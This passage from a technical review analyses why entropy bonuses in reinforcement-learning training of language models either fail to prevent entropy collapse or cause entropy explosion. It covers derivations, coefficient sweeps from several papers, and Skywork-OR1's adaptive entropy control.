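| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME and AMC | 0.1 | explosion inferred | sudden drop |
| Cao and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DAPO-MATH-17K | not stated | reported as exploding | avg@k 40.8%, against 34.9% for plain GRPO |
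| Cao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO-MATH-17K | not stated | reported as exploding | avg@16 39.6%, against 38.7% for plain GRPO |

(Cao and colleagues show the explosion in a single set of training curves and don't say which of their models it belongs to.)

### How general is the pattern?

Some practitioners believe that no fixed coefficient works well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which gives practical lessons from training language models with reinforcement learning, describes runs that either collapsed or degenerated into noise depending on the coefficient. It attributes this to the bonus staying constant while the pressure toward collapse changes during training. A coefficient that balances this pressure at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 or too strong at step 400.

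There is some evidence that the pressure on entropy changes during training. Cui and colleagues trained 11 models for 2,400 gradient steps without entropy control, and on average 73% of the total fall in entropy happened in the first 200 steps. Part of the later slowdown is unavoidable, because a model with almost no entropy can't lose much more. But a bonus strong enough to resist the early fall could easily be too strong once that fall is over, which would fit the problems Shen observed late in training.

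The evidence suggests that a usable range of coefficients often exists, so "no stable middle" is too strong as a general statement. Cui and colleagues held entropy stable with a coefficient of 0.005, and He and colleagues got better scores with the same value in their early runs. Zhang and colleagues found that moderate increases in the coefficient helped on hard problems. But the usable range appears to be narrow and to vary with the data and setup, and it may disappear as training continues. These papers report stability only for the length of their runs.

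The claim that entropy regularisation is highly sensitive to its coefficient in language-model training rests on fewer independent experiments than the citations suggest. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites a string of earlier works for it, but some of the agreement comes from papers citing one another. Zhang and colleagues cite Cui and colleagues for the claim that small coefficients fail and large ones cause explosions, and Cui and colleagues cite He and colleagues on sensitivity. The sensitivity itself is not much in doubt, since it appears in both sweeps and in He and colleagues' two-dataset test. But the experiments in the table whose data we know all used maths problems, so we know little about how wide the usable range of coefficients is for coding tasks, say, or for much larger models.

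Many teams have responded by dropping the bonus. Cui et al. and Zhang et al. both note that most recent training recipes, including *DAPO*, leave it out.

### Comparing coefficients across code bases

Some of the disagreement over $\lambda$ could come from differences in software and settings. The way a code base averages over tokens changes the weight of $\lambda$ relative to the reward at a given token only if the bonus and the reward are averaged differently. He and colleagues average over all tokens in the batch, while Zhang and colleagues average within each response first, but both teams treat the bonus and the reward part of the loss alike, so the relative weight is the same. Cui and colleagues define policy entropy as an average within each response but don't specify whether they average the reward part of their loss the same way, so their setup may have a mismatch.

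The number of gradient steps matters too, because the bonus contributes to every weight update. One hundred rounds of sampling meant 200 gradient steps in the Skywork-OR1 sweep, but 800 in the experiments Cui and colleagues ran to test their own methods. Cui and colleagues also used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, half the rate in He and colleagues' baseline. "Step 200" can therefore refer to very different amounts of training, and so can a report that a coefficient was stable for the whole run.

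He and colleagues found that entropy also collapses faster when they take more gradient steps on the same batch of responses, so the bonus has more to counteract. If Cui and colleagues also took eight steps per round in their coefficient sweep, that could explain why they needed a larger $\lambda$ than He and colleagues, who took two. This is a guess, since Cui and colleagues don't list that sweep's settings separately.

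Another easily missed difference between the studies is whether they use a KL penalty. He and colleagues had none in their sweep, while the GRPO objectives given by Zhang and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues include one. Because the reference model usually has moderate entropy, the penalty counteracts both entropy collapse and entropy explosion. Cui and colleagues found that a KL penalty without an entropy bonus stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy. A run with a KL penalty may therefore remain stable at an entropy coefficient that would destabilise a run without the penalty.

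Response length could affect how sensitive training is to the coefficient. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* argues that this sensitivity is inherent to entropy bonuses in long reasoning and that better tuning won't remove it. The sweeps are consistent with this. He and colleagues allowed responses of about 16,000 tokens and saw entropy explode at coefficients from 0.0005 upward, while Cui and colleagues, who set a limit of 8,192 tokens in their main experiments, saw no explosion at 0.005. This is weak support because the two setups differ in many other ways, and none of these papers varies response length while holding everything else fixed.

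Reusing a published coefficient would require matching all of these settings. Even then, the behaviour might still differ, because He and colleagues held them all constant in a test on two datasets and entropy moved in opposite directions.

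## Why does a small bonus fail to stop entropy collapse?

Reward training keeps making likely tokens more likely. A bonus with a small coefficient $\lambda$ can offset this only once the model is almost certain of its next token, when hardly any entropy is left. The reward and bonus gradients also shrink as the model becomes more certain, so a collapsed policy recovers slowly even if the trainers then raise $\lambda$.

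### When an update lowers entropy

Cui and colleagues derived how one update changes the entropy at a single position. Let $z_v$ be token $v$'s logit, its raw score before the softmax. If an update changes the logits by small amounts $\Delta z_v$, then

$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(v\mid s),\ \Delta z_v\big).$$

The covariance is positive when the likelier tokens tend to get the larger logit increases. Let $A(s,v)$ be the advantage of token $v$ and $\eta$ the learning rate. An ordinary policy-gradient step changes each logit by $\eta\,\pi(v\mid s)A(s,v)$, so

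$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(v\mid s),\ \pi(v\mid s)\,A(s,v)\big).$$

(For natural policy gradient, a variant that adjusts for how much each logit matters to the distribution, the second argument is just $A(s,v)$.)

Entropy falls when tokens that are already likely also have high advantage. This is usually the case in a competent model, because its most likely tokens lead to right answers more often than the alternatives do. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between token likelihood and advantage stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains why entropy kept falling.

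The derivation assumes that the change in the logits is small, because the formula is a first-order approximation. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* states another assumption, the "parameter-independent softmax", under which each token at each prefix has its own logit that training can change separately. A real model computes all its logits from shared weights, so an update on one sentence also changes its predictions in others. The version with advantages also assumes plain gradient ascent on fresh samples, with no clipping.

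### Does the formula fit real training?

Cui and colleagues report that the covariance and the measured entropy changes "matched exactly". However, Jin and colleagues recorded both advantage-based covariances during five training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found only weak rank correlations with the step-to-step change in entropy.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested the first formula instead, using the actual logit changes between checkpoints. The formula correctly predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases. The sizes agreed too, with a slope of 0.993 between predicted and observed changes and a median error of 12.7%.

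I read these results as compatible, because they test different links in the chain. The link from logits to entropy is close to plain calculus and holds up well. The link from advantages to logits is the doubtful one. Jin and colleagues suspect their optimiser, AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight according to its recent gradients, whereas the theory assumes plain gradient steps. Shared weights could also contribute, and so could noise, since entropy changes little in a single step. (Yu and colleagues used one random seed and one model family, and trained small add-on matrices rather than the full weights.)

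### Which tokens use up the entropy?

There is a practical difficulty with the covariance formula: it needs an advantage for every token in the vocabulary, and GRPO supplies advantages only for the tokens that the model sampled. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, point this out and derive the effect of a single sampled token $k$ with probability $p_k$:

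$$\Delta H\approx-\alpha\Big(S_k-\sum_i p_iS_i\Big),\qquad S_k=p_k\,(H+\log p_k),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate times the probability ratio times the advantage. If an update could raise just one logit, it would lower entropy whenever $p_k>e^{-H}$. At a position with 0.2 nats of entropy, that threshold is 0.82. The sum in the formula is a correction, needed because a GRPO step on one token moves all the other logits as well.

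Suppose there are two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The formula gives these entropy changes, in multiples of the step size $|\alpha|$:

| Sampled token | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely (0.9) | −0.040 | +0.040 |
| Unlikely (0.1) | +0.356 | −0.356 |

Rewarding a likely token lowers entropy, and so does penalising an unlikely one. Short summaries of the covariance result tend to omit the second case. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the guide to Cui and colleagues' code in the training library verl, mentions only likely and rare tokens with high advantage. Yu and colleagues correct this by noting that lowering an unlikely token's probability also sharpens the distribution. The covariance formula already accounts for this, so only the summaries need correcting.

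The unlikely token has nine times the effect per draw, but the model draws it a ninth as often. If both tokens had the same advantage, their average effects would cancel exactly. Wang and colleagues prove this for on-policy sampling with any number of tokens. Entropy therefore falls, on average, only because advantage covaries with probability.

In *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) define a token's entropy polarity as its predicted effect on entropy, positive if the update raises entropy and negative if it lowers it. They argue that collapse is easier to trigger than to reverse because the model samples likely tokens more often, and rewarding those usually lowers entropy. Because of the cancellation described above, sampling frequency alone can't cause a collapse. But it may well make one harder to reverse, since a nearly certain model almost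 never samples the unlikely tokens whose reward would raise entropy again.

The experiments mostly support the formulas' predictions about direction:

- Wang and colleagues trained only on selected tokens. Among rewarded tokens, updates with $S_k>0$ lowered entropy and updates with $S_k<0$ raised it. Among penalised tokens, the pattern reversed.
- Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without any negative-advantage tokens, and entropy was 0.015 nats. Without any positive-advantage tokens, it was 0.88. Ordinary GRPO with the same four steps per batch gave 0.018.
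- Zhang, Fu and colleagues kept only the updates with negative polarity. Reward improved early on, but entropy shrank rapidly. Keeping only those with positive polarity preserved entropy and weakened the learning of the reward.

Jin and colleagues conclude that positive-advantage tokens are the main cause of collapse. This fits the table, because most tokens in any response are likely. Rewarding a typical response therefore lowers entropy, and penalising one raises it, even though penalising some of its tokens lowers entropy.

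Those exceptions can be large. Zhang, Fu and colleagues found that a small fraction of updates accounts for much of the total effect on entropy. Yu and colleagues measured positive covariance, which lowers entropy, separately in right and wrong responses. In their 7-billion-parameter model after GRPO training, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 9.9% of the positive covariance in right responses and 91.8% in wrong ones. They selected the top 1% separately for each group, so these percentages don't show which group lowers entropy more overall. The top tokens in wrong responses probably had very low probabilities, because a token with below-average advantage contributes positive covariance only if its probability is also below average.

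Zhang, Fu and colleagues also found that updates that raise entropy cluster on connecting and structural words such as "and", "that", "first" and "step", while updates that lower it cluster on formulaic or answer-oriented words such as "find", "values", "product" and "final".

Most of the entropy loss happens early in training. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define the entropy flow of a step as the sum of the predicted entropy changes of all its tokens. In their GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the decreases far outweighed the increases during the first 50 steps. Entropy fell from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero, and the net flow then approached zero too.

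The same happened when they took one gradient step per batch instead of eight, so off-policy updates aren't necessary for collapse. (The one-step run had almost three times the learning rate, which may be why it collapsed so much faster than the one-step runs of He and colleagues or Jin and colleagues.) Xu and colleagues' estimate also weights tokens differently from Wang and colleagues' formula above. It has no correction term, and it multiplies $H+\log p_k$ by $(1-p_k)^2$ instead of $p_k$, so it gives very little weight to nearly certain tokens. I trust their measured entropy curves more than their estimates for individual tokens.

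### Where the reward and the bonus balance

Now add the bonus. Take a position with two possible tokens, where the better one has probability $p$ and its logit is higher by $z$, so that $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Let $\Delta A$ be the difference between the tokens' average advantages, and hold it fixed for now. Raising $z$ changes the expected advantage at the rate

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta A,$$

and changes the bonus at the rate

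$$-\lambda z\,p(1-p).$$

The total is $p(1-p)(\Delta A-\lambda z)$, which is zero at

$$z=\frac{\Delta A}{\lambda}.$$

Below this gap, the reward gradient is larger than the entropy bonus's gradient, and the model becomes more certain. With $\lambda=0.001$ and $\Delta A=1$, the two gradients balance at $z=1000$, where the other token has a probability of about $e^{-1000}$, which is effectively zero. With the same $\lambda$ and $\Delta A=0.01$, they balance at $z=10$, where $p$ is about 0.99995 and the entropy is 0.0005 nats.

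Real training would stop long before $z$ reached 1000, so smaller gaps matter more. At $p=0.95$, where entropy is 0.2 nats, the gap $z$ is 2.94. A bonus with $\lambda=0.001$ then cancels 0.3% of the reward gradient if $\Delta A=1$ and 29% if $\Delta A=0.01$, so entropy keeps falling in both cases.

| $\lambda$ | Balance for $\Delta A=1$ | Balance for $\Delta A=0.01$ | Entropy at balance for $\Delta A=0.01$ |
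|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $z=10{,}000$ | $z=100$ | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | $z=1000$ | $z=10$ | 0.0005 nats |
| 0.005 | $z=200$ | $z=2$ | 0.37 nats |
| 0.01 | $z=100$ | $z=1$ | 0.58 nats |

The last column resembles Cui and colleagues' sweep, in which a coefficient of 0.001 had little effect on entropy and 0.005 kept it stable. The match is partly luck, since a different choice of $\Delta A$ would shift the whole column. But for any $\Delta A$, entropy at the balance point falls roughly exponentially as $\Delta A/\lambda$ grows, so a modest increase in $\lambda$ can turn a bonus that does almost nothing into one that preserves a good deal of entropy.

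The table also shows that a bonus with $\lambda=0.005$ preserves entropy between tokens that hardly affect the result, such as two ways of phrasing the same step. It preserves almost none when the choice matters and $\Delta A$ is near 1. That may be fine if the model has correctly identified the better token, but the bonus offers almost no protection if the estimated advantage is wrong or the other token would become better after more training.

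No single $\lambda$ suits every position. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a fixed $\lambda$ doesn't adjust when the entropy dynamics change during training.

### What GRPO's normalisation changes

The fixed $\Delta A$ is a simplification. Individual GRPO advantages are typically around one in size, but $\Delta A$ is a difference between averages over many responses and can be much smaller. If half of the responses to a prompt are right, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5. A token that raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points over its alternative then has $\Delta A=1$, while one that raises it by 0.5 percentage points has $\Delta A=0.01$.

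As the model gets better at the prompt, the standard deviation shrinks. It is 0.24 when 15 of 16 responses are right, and the same half-point difference then gives $\Delta A\approx0.02$. At $\lambda=0.001$, the balance moves from $z=10$ to about 21, so the bonus preserves even less entropy.

Normalisation also has a large effect on a token that decides the result by itself. Without it, $\Delta A$ would be exactly 1. With groups of 16, the average GRPO gradient corresponds to a $\Delta A$ of about 1.9 at $p=0.5$, rising toward $\sqrt{15}\approx3.9$ as $p$ approaches 1. At $\lambda=0.001$, the balance would then lie near $z=3900$ instead of 1000. This average includes groups with uniform rewards, which contribute only bonus gradient. Removing them, as He and colleagues do, therefore shifts the balance further toward certainty.

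### Why a collapsed policy recovers slowly

Both gradients in the two-token example contain the factor $p(1-p)$. It cancels when we solve for the point where the gradients balance, but it affects how fast the policy moves. The factor is 0.25 at $p=0.5$, 0.0475 at $p=0.95$, and 0.000045 at $z=10$.

Suppose the trainers raise $\lambda$ after entropy has collapsed and the gap has reached $z=10$. If the new coefficient is still below $\Delta A/z$, the model keeps becoming more certain, only a little more slowly. A coefficient above that threshold reverses the direction, but the bonus gradient is still about 300 times weaker than it would be at $p=0.95$ with the same coefficient. Even with no reward difference, plain gradient steps would need about 250 times as many updates to reduce the gap from 10 to 9 as from 3 to 2.

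The reward would rarely help either, even if the other token had become the better choice, because the model would sample that token only about once in 22,000 draws. AdamW may speed up recovery somewhat, because it enlarges steps for weights whose recent gradients have all been small. But the same weights affect many positions, and larger gradients from other positions can keep those steps small.

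Shen proves a more general relation between low entropy and slow learning. For a softmax policy with independent logits and no entropy bonus,

$$\lVert\nabla V(\theta)\rVert\le 2H(\pi_\theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected reward and $\nabla V$ is its gradient. As entropy goes to zero, so must the gradient, and learning from reward comes to a halt. For a two-token choice that alone decides a reward of 0 or 1, with $p=0.99$, the gradient has a length of 0.014 and the bound is 0.11.

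The $H$ in this inequality is the entropy of the whole response, not the per-token average. For 10,000-token responses averaging 0.2 nats per token, the bound is 4,000. That is uninformative, because the gradient in this setting can't exceed 100 when the total reward is between 0 and 1. The bound becomes informative only when the whole response is close to deterministic. For a 1,000-token response, for example, it drops below 1 only when entropy averages less than 0.0005 nats per token.

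We also can't tell from a small gradient whether the model has finished learning or got stuck. A model that always gives the right answer has zero entropy and zero gradient, and so does one that always gives the same wrong answer. Shen's other bound separates the two cases. It limits the shortfall in reward to at most $g/C$, where $g$ is the length of the gradient. If the model gives every optimal response a tiny probability, $C$ is tiny too, so the shortfall can be large even when $g$ is almost zero.

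High entropy allows a large reward gradient but doesn't guarantee one. If a model chooses evenly between two synonyms that lead to equally good answers, entropy at that position is 0.69 nats but the reward gradient is zero. A bonus that preserves such choices keeps entropy from falling without giving the model anything more to learn from.

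## Why does a slightly larger bonus make entropy explode?

The bonus grows as the model spreads probability over its entire vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, although only a few of them make sense at most positions. When the reward and the bonus balance, each unsuitable token may have almost no probability, but there are so many that together they can have most of it. A small increase in $\lambda$ is enough to cause this.

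### Where nothing opposes the bonus

Suppose the next token has no effect on the reward, as in text after the final answer when the checker grades only the boxed answer. Every token then has the same expected advantage, so the reward gradient averages to zero and only the bonus acts. An even split between two sensible tokens gives 0.69 nats of entropy, while a uniform distribution over 150,000 tokens gives 11.9. Most of the bonus available at this position therefore comes from tokens that make no sense there.

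These tokens start out with very little probability. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, on average fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens have a probability above one in a million. It attributes the instability to the entropy formula, whose derivative with respect to a token's probability, $-(1+\log\pi)$, is largest for the least likely tokens. At most 10,000 tokens can have a probability of 0.0001 or more, so the derivatives for the remaining 142,064 sum to at least 1.17 million.

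As the paper notes, that sum describes pressure on probabilities, not the actual change in the model's weights. The two differ greatly because, under a softmax, the bonus gradient on a token's logit is $-\lambda\pi(\log\pi+H)$, and the factor $\pi$ makes it tiny for an unlikely token. With $\pi=10^{-10}$ and $H=0.2$, it is about $2\times10^{-9}\lambda$. If every token had a separate logit, the logits of unlikely tokens would hardly move during a normal training run.

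A real model computes its logits from shared weights, so an update can raise its entropy by shrinking all the gaps between logits at once. Suppose one token has nearly all the probability and 150,000 others have $10^{-10}$ each, or 0.0015% in total. Halving every gap raises each one's odds relative to the top token from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-5}$, which gives them 60% of the probability in total. This is a likely way for entropy to explode, though none of the experiments here isolates it.

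In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with $\lambda=0.005$, and entropy had exploded by step 40. With $\lambda=0.001$, it didn't. After the explosion, the model's distribution for the first token on a sample AIME 2024 problem was almost uniform over the vocabulary, with many meaningless tokens ranked near the top. Entropy was high at nearly every position, whereas in the original model it had been high at only a small share of tokens.

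### One right token and 150,000 wrong ones

The simplest case with a reward has a single step, one right token with a reward of 1, and 150,000 wrong tokens with a reward of 0. The policy that maximises reward plus bonus is $\pi\propto\exp(r/\lambda)$, as in soft actor-critic, so the right token has probability

$$p=\frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{e^{1/\lambda}+150{,}000}.$$

| $\lambda$ | Probability of the right token | Entropy (nats) |
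|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9997 | 0.006 |
| 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 0.07 | 0.91 | 1.3 |
| 0.08 | 0.64 | 4.9 |
| 0.09 | 0.31 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 10.8 |

The right token's probability falls at $\lambda=0.1$ because there are so many wrong tokens. With only one wrong token, it would still be 0.99995.

The threshold is at $\lambda=1/\ln 150{,}000\approx0.084$, where the log-odds of the right token against all the others together, $1/\lambda-\ln 150{,}000$, reach zero. Because the odds depend exponentially on $1/\lambda$, entropy changes abruptly around this point. Keeping it between 0.1 and 0.4 nats would require a $\lambda$ between about 0.0585 and 0.064, a range of only 9%. The range is wider for a real model, because it also has plausible alternatives to choose from and its positions differ.

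All the explosions in the coefficient sweeps happened well below 0.084. One reason is that a single token rarely decides the whole reward. If the right token's average advantage exceeds that of the others by $\Delta A$, the threshold is

$$\lambda=\frac{\Delta A}{\ln 150{,}000}.$$

For $\Delta A=0.01$ and 150,000 alternatives, the threshold $\lambda=\Delta A/\ln(150{,}000)$ is 0.00084. Above it, at $\lambda=0.001$, the entropy is 10.8 nats, compared with 0.0005 nats in the two-token case.

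The smallest coefficient at which entropy exploded in the sweep by He and colleagues was 0.0005, which corresponds to $\Delta A\approx0.006$. When half of the responses are right, this equals a 0.3 percentage point difference in the chance of success. A stray token in the middle of a long solution could easily lower the chance of success by less than that, because the model can often ignore it. The effect is this small only while stray tokens are rare, but the bonus pushes up their probability at every position at once.

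The reward also responds more slowly than the bonus. The bonus gradient uses the full distribution at every position, whereas the reward can lower the probability of an unsuitable token only after the model samples it. A batch of 1,024 responses with 5,000 tokens each has about 5 million positions. If unsuitable tokens have a total probability of one in a million at each position, the batch contains about five of them, and an effect of 0.006 is hard to detect among advantages that are typically around one.

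### Longer responses

Now let the response have $T$ tokens, and let exactly one of the $150{,}000^T$ possible responses be right. If the objective adds up entropy over the whole response, the same formula applies to complete responses, and the threshold becomes

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{T\ln 150{,}000}.$$

It is 0.00084 for 100 tokens, 0.000084 for 1,000 and 0.0000084 for 10,000.

This $1/T$ rule doesn't apply to the usual per-token bonus, mainly because the usual gradient gives a token no credit for the entropy of the text that follows it. An early wrong token is credited only with the entropy at its own position, whereas summed entropy would also credit it with the bonus for thousands of random tokens afterwards. Averaging over tokens explains less of the difference, since most code averages the reward part of the loss in the same way, which leaves the ratio between the two terms unchanged.

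We can find the threshold for the usual bonus by working backward from the last token. The value of the right token at each position is the chance of getting all the remaining tokens right. At $\lambda=0.05$, the last token is right with probability 0.9997, so the right token before it has a slightly lower value. These losses compound, and the chance of a right response collapses for lengths beyond about 200 tokens. At $\lambda=0.01$, it would not collapse at any realistic length. For 10,000 tokens, the threshold is about 0.041, roughly half the one-token value. Length therefore matters much less than the $1/T$ rule implies, at least in this idealised problem.

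Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, make a simpler argument about length. If the bonus moves a total probability of $\varepsilon$ to invalid tokens at each step, a response of $T$ tokens stays coherent with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, that is 95% for 512 tokens and 44% for 8,192. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the probabilities fall to 60% and 0.03%. The formula assumes that a single invalid token ruins the response. A model that corrects its mistakes would do better, but at these lengths it would have to correct nearly all of them.

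They tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and a per-token bonus under different length limits. The tasks were MATH, a set of competition problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target.

- On MATH, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy at a limit of 512 tokens. From 4,096 tokens upward, every coefficient they tried reduced it.
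- On Countdown, the same two coefficients helped at a limit of 32 tokens, while 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points.
- At 512 tokens on Countdown, a coefficient of 0.01 cost 64.1 points. Accuracy without a bonus was 64.12%, so almost nothing was left. Even 0.0001 no longer helped.

This is better evidence on length than a comparison between different teams' sweeps, because only the limit and the coefficient change. It still doesn't show that invalid tokens caused the losses, because it compares only accuracy, which a mild bonus could lower without making entropy explode. The 1.5-billion-parameter model may also recover from mistakes less often than a larger reasoning model would.

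### Shen's bound and the test with 100,000 actions

The bias in Shen's bound for training with a bonus depends on both vocabulary size and response length. With entropy summed over the response, the full bound on the shortfall in reward is

$$\frac{g^2}{2\lambda C_\lambda}+\lambda\big(T\ln|V|-\ln|Y^*|\big),$$

where $g$ is the length of the gradient of reward plus bonus, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $|Y^*|$ is the number of optimal responses to the prompt.

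The first term, which accounts for the faster convergence in theory, bounds how far training still is from the best sum of reward and bonus. But $C_\lambda$ depends on the squared probability of reaching a prefix and then choosing its least likely token, taken at the prefix where this probability is smallest. Shen's formula also divides by the number of possible prefixes. A single token with probability $10^{-10}$ contributes a factor of $10^{-20}$. For a language model, the first term is therefore enormous unless the gradient is almost exactly zero, so the theoretical speed-up helps little in practice.

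The second term is the bias, the reward that the policy may sacrifice for entropy. $T\ln|V|$ is the highest possible response entropy, and $\ln|Y^*|$ is the most entropy a policy can have while giving only optimal responses. With 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 150,000, one optimal response and $\lambda=0.001$, the bias term is 11.9, which is too large to be informative if the reward can't exceed 1. It drops below 1 only for $\lambda<0.000084$, the summed-entropy threshold from before. Having more optimal responses helps little. If two tokens are acceptable at every position, there are $2^{1000}$ optimal responses, but the bias term falls only to 11.2.

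This is a worst case, because the proof replaces the policy's actual entropy with the maximum. Before that step, the proof bounds the bias by $\lambda$ times the actual response entropy, which is 0.2 in the same example for a policy with 0.2 nats per token. The bound therefore describes how much reward an exploded policy could lose, but doesn't predict whether entropy will explode.

Shen's experiment on an artificial problem with 100,000 actions measures something else. The task has one step. The optimal actions earn a reward of 1, another 500 earn 0.2, and the rest earn nothing. To imitate pre-training, Shen gave the optimal actions and 500 others higher initial logits on average. Training used batches of 64 samples. Averaged over 20 runs, the bonus helped when there were 10 or 15 optimal actions but not when there were 5 or 1.

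The best coefficients for the ordinary bonus in a grid search were 0.0005 to 0.0007. The explosion threshold for 100,000 actions is about 0.087, more than 100 times higher. The largest possible bias at $\lambda=0.0007$ is 0.008, so bias can't explain why the bonus stopped helping.

A more likely reason is that the policy seldom finds the optimal actions. With the given starting logits, a single optimal action has an initial probability of about 0.00003, so it appears roughly once in 580 batches. With 15 optimal actions, one appears about every 39 batches. The actions worth 0.2 appear far more often, so the policy can settle on them first. The test shows that a bonus helps less when good actions are rare. But the policy starts with about 11 nats of entropy, close to what a language model has after an explosion, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when a confident language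 model begins to spread its probability.

### How an explosion feeds itself

Once a model starts sampling unsuitable tokens, several effects can speed up the rise in entropy. The most direct is that an unsuitable token makes the prefix unlike anything the model saw in earlier training, so the model may be less certain about what comes next. That uncertainty makes another unsuitable token more likely. Jiang and colleagues suggest this "chain reaction" as a possible explanation but don't test it separately.

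Bad prefixes can't be the full explanation. In the paper's own example, the distribution for the first token of a response also became almost uniform, even though no generated text comes before it. The bonus, or weight changes that began at other positions, must have flattened that distribution.

More odd tokens also mean more failed responses. Some reach a wrong answer, and others hit the length limit before answering, in which case He and colleagues score them as zero. One of Shen's runs used a constant coefficient and a bonus restricted to more likely tokens. Its responses grew longer and repeated their reasoning as entropy exploded mid-training, though test scores were barely worse.

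As failures become common, groups in which all responses fail become common too. With 16 independent responses per prompt, the share of groups with uniform rewards is $p^{16}+(1-p)^{16}$, where $p$ is the success rate:

| Success rate | Groups with uniform rewards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 1% | 85% |

Only the bonus acts on these groups. If response lengths are similar, a success rate of 1% therefore makes the bonus nearly seven times as strong, relative to the reward, as it would be without these groups. The reward is then even less able to offset the bonus's push toward unsuitable tokens.

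Zero-advantage groups can speed up an entropy explosion, but one can happen without them. In He and colleagues' coefficient sweep, entropy exploded at four of the five coefficients even though their pipeline removes these groups. Removing them would also make the reward gradient much noisier at a success rate of 1%, because only about 10 of 64 prompts would remain.

Failed responses in the remaining groups can add to the rise, because penalising a typical response raises entropy. Jin and colleagues point out that the penalty takes probability from the response's likely tokens, and some of it goes to unlikely tokens that the model didn't sample. In a group with 15 failures and one success, most of the text has a negative advantage, although the success has a much larger positive one.

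He et al. also suspect that applying the bonus over the full vocabulary contributes to unstable entropy. They saw this instability when they took many gradient steps per batch, even with a coefficient that adjusted during training, and they speculate that the bonus raised the probability of many unintended tokens.

### Does a fixed bonus have an equilibrium?

In the one-step problem, a fixed bonus with any positive $\lambda$ has an equilibrium, although runs that either collapse or explode, such as the agent training in *What Broke & Why*, can give the impression that it has none. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities and entropy is strictly concave, so for each positive $\lambda$ exactly one policy is best. At $\lambda=0.1$, that policy is useless, with 10.8 nats of entropy, but training that ends up there has still reached its equilibrium.

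In language-model training, however, the equilibrium moves. Suppose an unsuitable token at some position would ruin 2% of the responses that would otherwise be right. If the success rate is $p$, this lowers the chance of success by $0.02p$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$\Delta A\approx0.02\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

With $\lambda=0.001$ and a success rate of 50%, $\Delta A$ is 0.02, and the unsuitable tokens have a total probability of 0.03% at equilibrium. At a success rate of 20%, $\Delta A$ is 0.01 and the total is 87%. At 90%, $\Delta A$ is 0.06 and the total is practically zero.

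Changing the dataset could thus move the equilibrium from near-certainty to near-randomness even with $\lambda$ fixed. This might explain why entropy went up instead of down when He and colleagues switched datasets at $\lambda=0.001$, but they don't say which dataset was harder. Difficulty is unlikely to be the only factor. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found that a larger coefficient improved accuracy on hard problems and reduced it on easy ones, which this calculation alone wouldn't suggest.

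The equilibrium also shifts as the policy changes. As the model improves, $p$ and $\Delta A$ rise, and a bonus that once preserved entropy becomes too weak. If unsuitable tokens start to lower the success rate, $\Delta A$ falls, which favours more unsuitable tokens and lowers the success rate further. With shared weights and many positions, the same $\lambda$ may then allow two stable outcomes. In one, the text is clean, and each unsuitable token hurts the chance of success enough to stay rare. In the other, nearly every response fails anyway, so one more unsuitable token makes no difference. A run could stay in the clean state for hundreds of steps and leave it after a modest disturbance, so entropy would seem to explode suddenly at a coefficient that had looked safe.

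The run in which Cui and colleagues held entropy steady at $\lambda=0.005$ is consistent with this account. It shows that a useful equilibrium can last for the length of an experiment. To maintain it for longer, $\lambda$ would have to change as the success rate and the harm done by a stray token change, and trainers can't measure that harm directly.

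## How does Skywork-OR1's adaptive entropy control work, and what did it show?

When training Skywork-OR1, a family of three reasoning models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, He and colleagues adjusted the coefficient of the entropy bonus using entropy itself, which is easy to measure at every step. Their method, adaptive entropy control, strengthens the bonus while entropy is below 0.2 nats and switches it off while entropy is higher. It prevented entropy collapse in a setup where entropy otherwise collapsed quickly. It is much less clear whether the method improved the released models, because a 7-billion-parameter model they trained without it scored about as well.

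### The rule and a worked example

The rule uses two coefficients. The stored coefficient $c_k$ changes after every training step $k$, and the applied coefficient $\lambda_k$ multiplies the bonus in the loss. If $e_k$ is the measured entropy, then

$$\lambda_k=\begin{cases}c_k & \text{if } e_k\le 0.2\\ 0 & \text{if } e_k>0.2\end{cases}\qquad\qquad c_{k+1}=\begin{cases}c_k+0.005 & \text{if } e_k<0.2\\ c_k-0.005 & \text{if } e_k>0.2\end{cases}$$

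with $c_0=0$. The trainers estimate $e_k$ from the responses that the model has just sampled. If they take several gradient steps on those responses, all of the steps use the same reading and the same $\lambda_k$.

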